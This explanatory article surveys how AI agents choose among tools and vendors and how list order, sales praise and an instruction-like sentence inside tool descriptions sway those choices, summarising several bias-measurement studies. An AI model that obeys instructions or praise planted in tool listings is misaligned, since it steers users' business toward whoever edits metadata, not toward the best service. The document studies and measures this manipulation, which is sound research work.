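# How AI agents choose among tools and vendors, and how that choice gets manipulated

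## How an AI agent arrives at a tool, product or vendor

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling outside software, browsing websites or writing code, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies with text. To act, an agent often has to choose among companies that sell the same kind of product, such as weather data, email delivery, headphones or database hosting. Its choice sends business to one of them, often without anyone reviewing the decision.

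A *tool* is an outside service or function that an agent can call, such as a weather service or an email sender. A *listing* is what the agent reads about a tool or product before choosing: its name, description, parameters (the blanks that a caller fills in), price and labels. Many listings describe nearly the same thing. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined 367,174 tool records and found that 169 were named "send_email".

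### One request, from catalog to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What is the weather in Paris?" The model's training data doesn't include today's weather, so it needs a tool. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides what happens next into planning, selection, calling and response. In planning, the model works out what the user wants and splits a complicated request into parts. The Paris question has only one part, so selection starts almost at once.

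When a catalog is large, selection begins with a search. A marketplace for software services such as RapidAPI offers far more tools than a model can read about at once, so a search program, or *retriever*, ranks them against the request and passes on the top few. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, the listings from a typical setup with five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens (short chunks of text) before Claude, Anthropic's model, does any work. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. When tool search is on, Claude writes a query, such as "weather", and Anthropic's servers match it against the names, descriptions and parameters in the catalog. By default, the search returns at most five tools. A weather service that doesn't match the query is excluded at this stage, even if its forecasts are good.

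Several parties share control of the shortlist. The provider writes the words that the search has to match, the application's developer supplies the catalog, and whoever runs the search sets the matching rule. OpenAI's *Tool search* documentation describes both hosted and client-executed search. In hosted search, OpenAI searches the tools that the application has declared. In client-executed search, the application looks up tools by any rule its developer chooses and gives the model the results. Before either search runs, OpenAI's models read the name and description of each searchable tool or, where the developer has grouped tools, only those of the group. If a group is poorly described, the model may therefore miss a well-described tool inside it.

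The surviving listings then enter the model's *context*, the text it works from. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that servers use to describe their tools to agents and return results. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The project that maintains the standard reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, though downloads are only a loose measure of use (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

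The example in the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a weather tool. Its name is "get_weather", its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its one required parameter is the location, explained as "City name or zip code". The model has little other information about the tool. As Li and colleagues point out, it never sees the implementation, the program that does the work. The specification also has no standard fields for a tool's accuracy, speed or price. Providers who want the model to have this information must put it in the description, and those with slow or unreliable service have no reason to.

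Each provider's server returns its tools in some order, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends keeping that order the same from one request to the next so that applications can reuse stored copies of the list. If being listed first is an advantage, the same tool therefore keeps it. When an application uses several servers, the *harness* (the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and built-in skills) joins their lists together, and the harness maker decides whose tools come first.

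The model then picks a tool by producing structured text with the name "get_weather" and the location "Paris". This text does nothing until the harness reads it and sends the call to the provider's server. The harness receives a temperature and a description such as "Partly cloudy", and adds the result to the context. The model then either writes its answer or calls another tool.

Training has a lot to do with which tool a model picks, and the model's developer controls the training. Application developers can also intervene, and users may be able to. OpenAI's *Using tools* guide describes a setting, "tool_choice", that lets an application's developer steer or dictate whether the model uses a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that applications make tool use visible and that a person always be able to refuse a call. The recommendation doesn't ask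 applications to show the alternatives the model passed over, so a user who approves a call may not know what they were.

### Directories and harnesses

An agent can only use tools that someone has made available to it. A *directory*, which some operators call a registry, is a catalog from which agents or users select tools from many providers.

The official MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, but not the code itself. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* page explains that publishers must prove that they control the web domain or GitHub account they publish under (GitHub is a site for hosting code). This ties a server to its owner but doesn't establish that the server is any good, and the registry leaves security scanning to others. When the project announced the registry, Model Context Protocol (2025) called the entries "self-reported information"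 that downstream marketplaces would rework for their own users. Those marketplaces add curation and ratings.

The large AI companies' directories have more influence over what users and agents find. Anthropic runs one catalog for all its Claude products and ranks the entries by usage, much as app stores do. Any entry can also appear in a conversation as a "Suggested Connector" when it is relevant to the user's task. OpenAI's directory has a "Popular" category, suggestions in conversation and a badge for plugins (packages of tools and instructions) that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* help page, ChatGPT automatically uses an installed plugin when it is relevant to a request. Under OpenAI's guidelines for app developers, very useful apps with high user satisfaction may get better placement or be suggested proactively.

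Ranking tools by usage makes sense when people do the choosing, since popularity is some evidence of quality. That evidence is less clear if agents generate part of the usage. A tool that agents pick for a reason unrelated to quality could climb the ranking, reach more users and be picked even more often.

Users and their employers keep some control over which tools an agent uses. In ChatGPT, a user can name a plugin with an @ mention, and a workplace administrator can install plugins for everyone or disable them. On Anthropic's plans for organizations, an owner generally has to add a connector before members can use it.

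Harnesses matter just as much and get less attention. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model: the loop that alternates between thinking and acting, the tools, context management, safety controls, sub-agent coordination and the means of adding extensions. ("Harness" can also mean software that runs an agent through a set of test tasks, which is a different thing.) The paper examines the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding, and finds that they vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines, gives the model a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, comes with 43. Eight of the eleven support MCP.

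A harness maker can favor its own tools through the way it loads them. Hermes, a harness from the AI company Nous Research, loads its core tools, including web search and a browser, directly into the model's context by default, while the model may have to search for tools from MCP servers. This default makes engineering sense because agents need the core tools all the time, but it may put an outside company's web search at a disadvantage to the built-in one. The same model could face different options in another harness, so findings about an agent's choices apply to a particular model in a particular harness.

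Anthropic and OpenAI each develop models, ship a coding harness and run a directory. An outside vendor that competes with one of their services controls little beyond its own directory listing.

### Calling, buying and building

Agents choose among suppliers mainly when they call tools, buy products, or write vendors' services into code. The Paris question is an example of the first, where the listings are short texts, the options may be interchangeable, and a bad pick gives the user one poor answer. The choice matters commercially because a widely used model repeats even a small preference across every user with a similar request.

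A shopping agent reads a page of competing products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which introduces a mock online store for testing such agents, separates product attributes (price, rating, reviews, descriptive text) from what the platform controls (position on the page, promotions, sponsorship). The products usually differ in ways that should matter. One pair of headphones may be cheaper while another has better reviews, and preferring either could be reasonable. The seller and the store both influence what the agent reads, and the user's money is at stake.

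Writing code differs from the other cases because the agent may have no list of options to choose from. For example, a coding agent asked to add payments to a website has to choose a payment company. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) notes that generating code often means deciding which programming languages, libraries, services or APIs to use (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Unless the user or the harness supplies candidates, or the agent searches for some, they come from what the model learned in training. The choice also lasts, because the finished program keeps calling the vendor, and its owner may keep paying for the service, until someone rewrites that part of the code.

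Coding agents add outside dependencies without explicit instruction, according to *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers can try to influence this by writing standing instructions in a file that the agent reads before each task, adding packaged instructions known as skills, or connecting particular MCP servers. The experiment is designed to test which of these reliably changes the agent's decision, and whether a flat prohibition works better than a stated preference.

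### What a pick is worth to a provider

Many tool marketplaces charge by the request, so someone earns money each time an agent calls a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues roughly estimate the revenue for RapidAPI, which handles over 9 billion requests a month and recommends charging at least $0.00003 per request. That comes to $270,000 a month, or $3.24 million a year. This is modest for an entire marketplace, but it assumes the lowest recommended price for every request, and nobody knows how much of the traffic comes from agents. At some companies, agents' share is no longer small. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, says agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The figure comes from a testimonial in the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement, so both Honeycomb and the project had reason to promote it.

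Providers who want their tools picked more often can follow OpenAI's guide for developers. *Optimize Metadata* explains that ChatGPT and Codex decide when to call a tool based on its metadata, meaning its listing, and advises, "Treat metadata like product copy". A developer first collects test prompts that name the product, prompts that describe the outcome a user wants without naming it, and prompts that another tool should handle. The tool's name should pair a domain with an action, as in "calendar.create_event". Its description should open with "Use this when…" and mention the cases where the tool doesn't apply. The developer then runs the prompts, records whether the right tool ran and whether it ran every time it should have, changes one field, and repeats. OpenAI recommends reviewing the call records weekly after launch.

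Other official advice is similar. OpenAI's *Define tools* page has a heading "Write descriptions for selection" and advises developers to describe the user's intent and explain how the tool differs from similar ones. Anthropic suggests using keywords that match how users describe their tasks.

Most of this is good advice. An agent that reads a vague listing will call the wrong tool, and OpenAI wants developers to reduce accidental calls and narrow a tool's scope when it runs in the wrong place. But when two tools do the same job equally well, the prompts that describe an outcome without naming a product measure how often the agent picks the developer's tool over its rival. The routine that made the listing clearer can then just as easily make it more persuasive. The developer also decides which requests its tool should leave to others. A company with the staff to repeat the exercise every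 week can gain picks from one that wrote its description once, even if their services are the same.

### Where a preference can come from

An agent may have a good reason to keep calling the same weather service, such as a listing that mentions the hourly forecasts the user wanted. But the preference can also come from sources unrelated to the user's needs.

Training data is the hardest influence on an agent's choice to inspect. A model trained on a thousand tutorials for one vendor and three for another may favor the first, and this could happen without anyone intending it. Further training by the model's developer might add other preferences, including for the developer's own services. The wording of a tool's listing is easier to inspect, since the provider wrote it and anyone with access to the listing can read it. The order in which tools are listed is also easier to inspect, and may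 be an accident of how the harness joined its lists or the result of a directory's ranking.

A harness maker can steer the choice more directly by adding a line that tells the model to prefer a certain service. This line comes before the user's request, and the user may never see it. Payment can influence the agent only indirectly. A company can pay for a higher position, a label, a line in the instructions or more flattering text, and the model may be unable to tell a paid position from an earned one.

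An agent might choose one weather service for Paris because its forecasts are better, its name is better known, it came first in the list or there was a commercial deal. The logged call would look the same in each case, so reading more of the same log won't identify the reason. To find it, someone has to change one of these factors, hold the others fixed and see whether the agent's choice changes.

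## Designing a test of whether a choice is biased

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 weather questions and five weather tools, and the agent calls one of the tools 60 times. That tool may have the best forecasts, so before calling the choice biased, the tester has to work out what an unbiased agent would have done with the same questions and tools.

Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as a model's systematic tendency to favor certain tools "for reasons unrelated to the APIs' true relevance or utility for the task". Counting a model's picks isn't enough to establish this bias, so researchers compare the picks with four kinds of baseline: equal shares among equivalent tools, the best option in a set where one is objectively best, the model's picks when one feature of the same listing is changed, and the choices of models whose developers have no stake in the outcome.

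### Equal shares among equivalent tools

If five tools can all answer a question equally well, an unbiased agent should pick each about a fifth of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measure the departure from equal shares by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions. For K tools, where Pᵢ is the share of picks that goes to tool i, the bias across tools is:

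δ(tools) = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Suppose the five weather tools get 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the picks. Their gaps from an equal share of 20% are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 80. Half of that is 40 points, so the distance is 0.40. To make the shares equal, 40 of every 100 picks would have to move from the first tool to the others, with 10 going to the third and 15 to each of the last two. With five tools, the distance ranges from 0, when the picks are evenly split, to 0.80, when the agent always calls the same tool.

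The bias across positions has the same formula, with Qᵢ as the share of picks that goes to whichever tool is in position i:

δ(positions) = ½ × Σ |Qᵢ − 1/K|

An agent that always calls the first tool on the list would score 0.80 across positions. If the tester rotates the list so that each provider's tool comes first equally often, the same agent scores 0 across providers. An agent that always calls one provider's tool, wherever it appears, would score 0 across positions and 0.80 across providers. Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two scores, which gives 0.40 for both agents. A tester should report the two scores separately, because shuffling the list would spread the first agent's picks evenly among providers but would not change the second's.

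Equal shares are a good baseline for comparing models, or one agent before and after a repair, because measuring against them gives one number for how unevenly an agent chooses among providers. The number doesn't identify the cause or the favored provider, so two models that both score 0.40 may favor different ones.

### How uneven a fair agent looks

Even a fair agent rarely produces equal shares, just as ten coin tosses often don't give five heads. Since the distance from equal shares can't go below zero, chance can only push a fair agent's score up. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) gives a formula for the average size of this error.

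In 50 trials with five tools, a fair agent should call each tool 10 times on average, but each count typically differs from 10 by about 2.2. The five differences add up to about 11.2, and half of that divided by 50 gives a distance from an even split of about 0.11. In 500 trials, each count typically differs from 100 by about 7.1, and the distance averages about 0.04. A distance of 0.10 is therefore consistent with chance after 50 trials but suggests bias after 500.

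Some fair runs will score well above these averages, and Berend and Kontorovich also prove a limit on how often that happens. (They don't halve the sum, so their distances are twice the ones here.) By their limit, a fair agent scores above roughly 0.29 in at most 5% of 50-trial tests, and above roughly 0.09 in at most 5% of 500-trial tests. The weather example's 0.40 would be hard to attribute to chance even after 50 trials. The limit is conservative, so a tester can get a tighter cutoff by simulating a fair agent a few thousand times.

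All of this assumes the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Blankenstein and colleagues run each model 500 times on each group of tools, but use only 100 different queries, each with five list orders. If a model picked the same tool in all five runs of a query, the 500 runs would carry no more information than 100, and a fair agent would average about 0.08 rather than 0.04. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* accounts for this with a clustered bootstrap, which redraws whole prompts from the data 10,000 times, keeping the five answers to each prompt together, and measures how much the result varies.

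### When equal shares are the wrong standard

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* rejects the equal-shares yardstick for its own experiment because equal shares make sense only if all the candidates are equally suitable, and software libraries (packages of ready-made code) rarely are. The researchers plan instead to report how often the agents pick the most popular library at each decision, and whether the same library leads in both coding tools and both programming languages. If one library takes more than half the picks at most decisions and the leader stays the same across tools and languages, they will conclude that the agents have systematic preferences, without having to claim that those preferences are unjustified.

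Tools with the same purpose can differ a great deal in quality. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Report on MCP Servers*, gave one model the same questions with seven web-search servers. Accuracy ranged from 64% with Bing's server to under 14% with DuckDuckGo's, and average response times ranged from less than 15 seconds to 231 seconds. *MCP-Flow* (2025) also found that weather servers built for the same tasks differed in quality, coverage and efficiency. An agent that divided its calls equally among such servers would treat the providers fairly but give the user worse results than choosing the better servers would.

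The objection also has some force against BiasBusters. BiasBusters grouped tools by comparing their listings, and it doesn't describe calling the services to compare their answers. When it later tried choosing at random among the suitable tools, one weather service still got too few calls. The paper suggests that the model may have had trouble using that service, in which case the service wasn't equivalent to the others in practice.

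To keep real differences between tools from explaining an agent's choice, a tester can either write matched listings for invented tools or run real tools on the test questions and keep only those with similar accuracy, speed and price. Invented tools give the tester more control because they have no hidden differences in quality, but they lack the familiar names that may drive real choices. Using real tools avoids this problem, though the tester has to recheck that they are equivalent whenever a service changes.

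The right standard for comparing tools also depends on what the test is meant to judge. Listings needn't state accuracy, so an agent may favor the most accurate search tool only because the name is familiar, in which case the user benefits by luck. A test of how the agent chooses should therefore use tools with matched listings, while a test of whether users and providers get a fair result should use tools that have been tested and found equivalent.

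### One objectively best option

Testers can avoid the argument about equal shares by making one option clearly better, so that any other pick is an error. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* uses products that are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or better rated, and even strong models sometimes fail to pick it. An agent choosing at random from a page of eight products would be wrong 87.5% of the time, which gives a baseline for the failure rate.

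Whether an agent's errors show bias depends on how they are distributed. An agent whose wrong picks mostly land on the first product has a position bias, while one whose wrong picks are spread evenly across the seven inferior products is careless. The size of the best product's advantage also matters, since an agent that overlooks a 1% discount may notice a 10% one. Real products seldom beat their rivals on everything, so a perfect score has limited meaning. It doesn't show how the agent breaks ties, when irrelevant influences can affect its choice most.

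### The same listing with one feature changed

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tests the influence of sales wording by pairing two listings and adding praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", to one of them. The effect is the difference between how often the agent picks that tool with the praise and how often it does without it. The two tools needn't be equally good, because the comparison is between two versions of the same listing.

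It is hard to change only one thing, because adding praise also makes a description longer. Wang builds each description from blocks: optional praise, a statement of function that both tools share, an optional specification, and neutral filler that evens out the length. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capability. Wang ran every pair in both orders and swapped the two tool names in half of the variants. Wang's earlier, exploratory experiments lacked some of these controls. Their sales text was longer and included words such as "fastest", so Wang uses them only to judge the direction of an effect, not its size.

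A well-controlled test of this kind shows that the feature caused the shift. Whether the shift is a bias depends on whether the feature should affect the choice. Empty praise and list position shouldn't, but a lower price should. The test can detect only the influences that the tester thought to vary.

### Comparison with unaffiliated models

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* compares each model with models from companies that have no stake in the services on offer, because a tester can't remove the developer's influence from a model and run it again. Suppose a Google model uses a Google service in 70% of the programs it writes, and unaffiliated models do so in 60%. The relevant figure is the 10-point difference, because the other 60 points could reflect the service's popularity or good documentation.

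The subtraction also removes any bias that all the models share. This shared bias could be large, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favored the same tools. A positive difference doesn't show what caused it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* warns against reading its results as evidence of intent.

### Running the test

The first step is to build clusters of equivalent tools. From a large collection of RapidAPI tools, Blankenstein and colleagues chose some that do general tasks, such as translation. They used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings are close together, to find each tool's nearest neighbors. They then used GPT-4 to repeatedly remove tools that couldn't do the same task. After checking the results by hand, they had 10 clusters of five tools each.

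Anyone who builds clusters from a public directory should also check that the tools run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers from a census of 24,135 and found that only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. Another 37.5% never started. Among the servers that ran, it found no near-duplicate descriptions by different authors. Searching for nearly identical text may therefore miss tools that do the same job, although a sample this small would also miss many duplicates in the full registry.

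The queries must name no provider, and every tool in the cluster must be able to answer them. Blankenstein and colleagues showed GPT-4 all five listings and asked it to write requests that any of the five tools could satisfy. Where its queries favored one vendor's features, they switched to templates with blanks for details such as a country or a topic. They then reviewed all 1,000 queries by hand. The build-versus-buy plan has a stricter check. Co-authors who didn't write a task flag any wording that hints at a library or a preferred answer, and the review ends only after two consecutive rounds without a flag.

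The test also needs to control for the order of the list. Five tools have 120 possible orders, but five rotations (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on) are enough to put each tool in each position once. BiasBusters runs every query in all five. Rotation mostly preserves which tools are neighbors, so it can't separate the effect of a tool's position from the effect of the listing just above it. Random shuffling can separate them, and it changed GPT-3.5's choices only slightly.

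Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat the runs. Blankenstein and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times, for a total of 15,000 runs per model. Coding sessions cost much more, and the build-versus-buy plan has only one session per condition. To see whether that is enough, the researchers will first run one project five times without special instructions. If fewer than 80% of its decisions are the same in all five runs, they will run every condition in the main experiment three times.

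Each run should start in a new conversation. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that agents tend to reuse tools they picked earlier, so one early pick could influence later trials. For the same reason, a test that asks only one question per conversation may understate the bias in longer conversations. The tester should also use the same model version throughout where possible. Blankenstein and colleagues got erratic results from DeepSeek, traced them to an unannounced model update partway through, and had to collect the data again.

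More runs let a test detect smaller effects. Wang reports a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, and calculates it as 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of the chance error). For an agent that picks a tool about half the time, 200 independent trials with the praise and 200 without can detect a shift of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the test can detect a shift of about 6 points. Some of Wang's smaller tests could detect only effects of 16 to 26 points, so finding no effect in those tests is weak evidence that none exists.

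The tester should fix the analysis before collecting the data, because someone who tries enough tools, queries and measures will eventually find a lopsided result. Wang fixed the hypotheses, listings and analysis before the main trials. The analysis covered 11 kinds of task, and Wang held back three more until the analysis was final, then ran them once. Wang labels every idea that was added later. However, the plan is stored in Wang's own repository, and an independent registry would give outsiders better proof of its date.

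Wang's plan also required each model to pass three sanity checks. In one, the edited listing offered the capability the task needed and its rival offered a worse one. A model that ignored this difference probably wasn't reading the listings, so if praise didn't affect its choices either, that would be weak evidence that it could resist praise.

Finally, someone has to check the automatic labels by hand. A tool call names the tool, but a program has to work out which company's services generated code uses. For *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, two authors independently labeled 400 of 60,845 outputs. They agreed on 93.25%, settled the other 27 cases, and used the results to improve the labeling program. The improved program then matched 99.25% of the human labels. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers tested the program on the same 400 outputs they had used to improve it,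 rather than on a fresh sample.

### Canary tools

A test with one right answer can show that an agent picked the wrong tool without showing why. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) adds flawed copies of real tools to the agent's list. Each copy has one kind of flaw, so the copy an agent calls indicates what kind of mistake it made.

| Type of canary | Example | What calling it suggests |
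|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | "find_online", a web search that returns stored data | The agent went by the name and missed the description |
| Parameter trap | "get_weather_v2", which needs a key the agent doesn't have | It didn't check whether it could fill in the parameters |
| Capability mirage | "advanced_convert_units", which promises "research-grade" power | It preferred the more impressive claim |
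| Prerequisite blindness | "private_read_file", which fails without a login | It overlooked an unstated requirement |
| Temporal decoy | "news_search_2023", for a question about the latest news | It ignored the date |
| Granularity trap | "get_forecast_mumbai", which takes no parameters | It picked a tool that was too narrow |

When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometers, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units" instead of the ordinary "convert_units". An ordinary test would record only that the agent chose the wrong tool, while the canary test also records that it was misled by an inflated claim, so a developer knows what to fix.

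Anand and Chattaraj ran eight models on 120 tasks. On average, 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls per task went to canaries, compared with 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Capability mirages were the most effective type of canary against the six larger models, which called them in 22% of the tasks that included one. The paper's baseline rate of zero was inevitable because the baseline runs contained no canaries.

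The tools' outputs have to look real. In early runs with placeholder results, the stronger models detected that the data was fake and stopped working on the tasks, which made them look less susceptible than they were. The other tools on the list also affect the result. When every task included all six types of trap, GPT-4.1 called capability mirages about half as often as before, so a trap rate measures how a model behaves with a particular list of tools.

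The labels also make the diagnosis look more certain than it is. When asked for a five-day forecast for Mumbai, Claude Opus 4.8 called "get_forecast_mumbai", which the test counted as a mistake because the intended answer was the general forecast tool. But a tool made for Mumbai isn't an obviously foolish choice. Similarly, an agent that believes a claim of extra precision may see no reason to turn down the precision.

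Anand and Chattaraj tested whether strong models were only spotting suspicious phrases. They replaced the claim of research-grade accuracy with "optimized variant with extended precision" and softened two other types of canary in the same way. The strongest models called the canaries about as often as before, which they take as evidence of reasoning. But GPT-4.1 called the capability mirages less often, in 49% of tasks instead of 58%. The original claim had attracted the model as well as making the canary look suspicious, and Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that their test can't fully separate the two effects.

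## Testing for the effects of list order and wording on tool choice

The simplest test of an agent's preferences is to give it two tools with identical listings, so that little besides their order can affect the choice. When Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4.1 in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, the model used the first tool 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6%.

*Advertising to Agents*, by a different Wang from Faghih's co-author, ran a similar test on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Both picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so with two tools, the first position got roughly 86% of the picks and the second 14%.

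How often a model picks the first tool listed varies between models and between studies. In Wang's earlier, exploratory runs with two identical neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first tool in 80 to 97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21%. Li and colleagues offered five models two order-placing tools that differed only in the name of the tool or its server. All five picked the first tool in 92 to 100% of trials, and the Claude model picked it every time. The difference between the two Claude results could come from the model version, the task or the way each test presented the tools. A tester therefore has to measure position preference in the agent being tested rather than correct for it using published results.

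### When order matters

Real tools rarely have identical listings. To see how much order matters when listings differ, Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models on their ten groups of five real tools. The table gives each model's average distance from equal shares, on the scale from 0 to 0.80.

| Model | Bias across tools | Bias across positions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
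| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Every score is well above the 0.04 to 0.08 that a fair agent would average by chance. The scores are averages across groups of tools, and the results differed widely between groups. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, all the models concentrated their picks on one tool, and some tools were picked up to ten times as often as others. Picks were more even among tools that identify the language of a text.

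In most groups, a model either kept choosing one tool regardless of its position in the list, or had no strong preference and chose whichever tools came early. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely on position when no tool clearly dominates. But part of this pattern is a mathematical result of rotating the list in the test. A very high score on one measure forces a low score on the other, regardless of what causes the model's choices.

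Wang's experiments avoid this problem by varying how much the listings differ, and they support the same conclusion. With identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano showed a 72-point gap between the two positions. The gap shrank to 47 points when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and it disappeared when only one of the two tools covered the place or language in the request. GPT-5.4-mini's gap also disappeared in that case, but it was as large with equivalent listings as with identical ones.

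Li and colleagues found that the format of a tool's parameters could also outweigh list order, but its name did not. The GPT model they tested picked the tool with separate top-level parameters in 97% of trials and split its picks almost evenly between the two positions.

When only one tool can do the job, list order may not matter. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) gave small open models a list of 15 different tools in five orders. The instruction-trained models with at least 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) chose correctly almost every time, regardless of where the right tool appeared in the list.

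Models may find it harder to choose from longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that their picks clustered near the front, most strongly in smaller models. The clustering remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers doesn't fully explain it. The tasks were general choices rather than tool calls, but a directory search that returns dozens of tools could have a similar effect.

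The mix of tools on the list also affects the result. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B different subsets of two, three or four tools from a set of five sentiment-analysis tools, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Bias rose or fell depending on which tools were in the subset, and shorter lists weren't consistently fairer. A bias score from one list may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another, even for the same model and task.

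### Praise and specifications

Wang's main experiment measured how much a provider can gain by praising its own tool. In each trial, the agent got one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool. The basic weather listing said that the tool retrieves a forecast for a location and described its inputs and outputs. Wang then added one of four kinds of praise, all four together, or a checkable specification.

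The table gives the change in how often each model picked the edited tool, in percentage points.

| Added text | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
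| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | One phrase of each kind | +44 | +43 |
| Specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km; model updated every 6 hours" | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool rose from 53% to 96%. For GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 47% to 90%. The smallest effects in the table are uncertain. For GPT-5.4-nano, the effects of authority and promised outcomes weren't statistically significant after Wang corrected for multiple tests. Wang tested GPT-5.4-mini on only three of the 11 kinds of task.

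On the three kinds of task that Wang had held back, the combined praise still added 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect on these tasks, but the tests were smaller and could easily have missed one. All the results are provisional because two raters still have to judge whether any of the phrases makes a checkable claim. They barely changed when the analysis included every phrase.

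A specification did no better than an uninformative superlative at getting a tool chosen. The difference was about 3 points for GPT-5.4-nano and less than 1 point for GPT-5.4-mini, and both could be due to chance. The models may have had good reason to respond to the specification, since a forecast on a 9 km grid may well be better than one from a tool that gives no resolution. But a user who asks for tomorrow's temperature may not need that detail, and the agent couldn't check it. The result is bad for honest providers, because calling a tool "world-class" could help it as much as measuring and publishing its resolution.

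In an exploratory test on four models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to a description that already had plenty of sales language. The share of picks fell by only 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini picked the description in 84% of trials with the inventions, compared with 96% without them. However, most of the models were already picking the sales version almost every time, so the test had little room to detect a further gain.

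Before Wang's study, Faghih and colleagues had tested a more direct sentence. It described the tool as the most effective one for the purpose and included an instruction to call it whenever possible. The tool with this sentence was used more than seven times as much as its rival. The published version of their paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), compares edits across 17 models and reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used suitably edited tools more than ten times as much as unedited ones. If an agent calls one tool or the other each time, a ten-to-one ratio means the edited tool gets about 91% of the calls.

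Wang used the same sentence as a sanity check. Compared with identical descriptions, it raised the edited tool's selection rate by 49 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 38 for GPT-5.4-mini. Since a tool with an identical rival starts at about 50%, GPT-5.4-nano picked the edited tool almost every time. A tester should measure this sentence separately from ordinary praise because it is partly an instruction to the model, and a model might learn to ignore instructions in a listing but still respond to praise such as "world-class".

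The exploratory runs covered more models but had looser controls. All five models favored the sales text over a neutral description of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 picked the sales version in about 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 68%. No single kind of praise had a noticeable effect on Claude's choices.

Claude's lower figure may partly reflect its preference for the second position. When a test balances the order, an agent that always picks the second tool will pick each description exactly half the time, so a strong position effect can hide a wording effect. Wang later looked at the two kinds of task in which Claude had almost no position preference and found that it picked the sales text in about 89% of trials. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only two kinds of task, but it is a good reason to report wording effects separately for each position.

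Whether praise in a tool's description outweighs list position depends on the model. GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with all four kinds of praise in 98% of trials when it was listed second, compared with 76% for a plain tool listed first. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were roughly equal, at 82% and 86%. A provider can therefore sometimes make up for a poor position by editing its description, but a tester who studies only one of the two effects won't know how much.

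Wang also tested descriptions taken from live directories. Given Brave Search's own sales copy and a listing for DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4-mini picked Brave in about 98% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in about 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in exactly half. Other pairs gave mixed results. These tests are closer to what agents encounter, but they can't isolate the effect of wording because the products and brands also differ.

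### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

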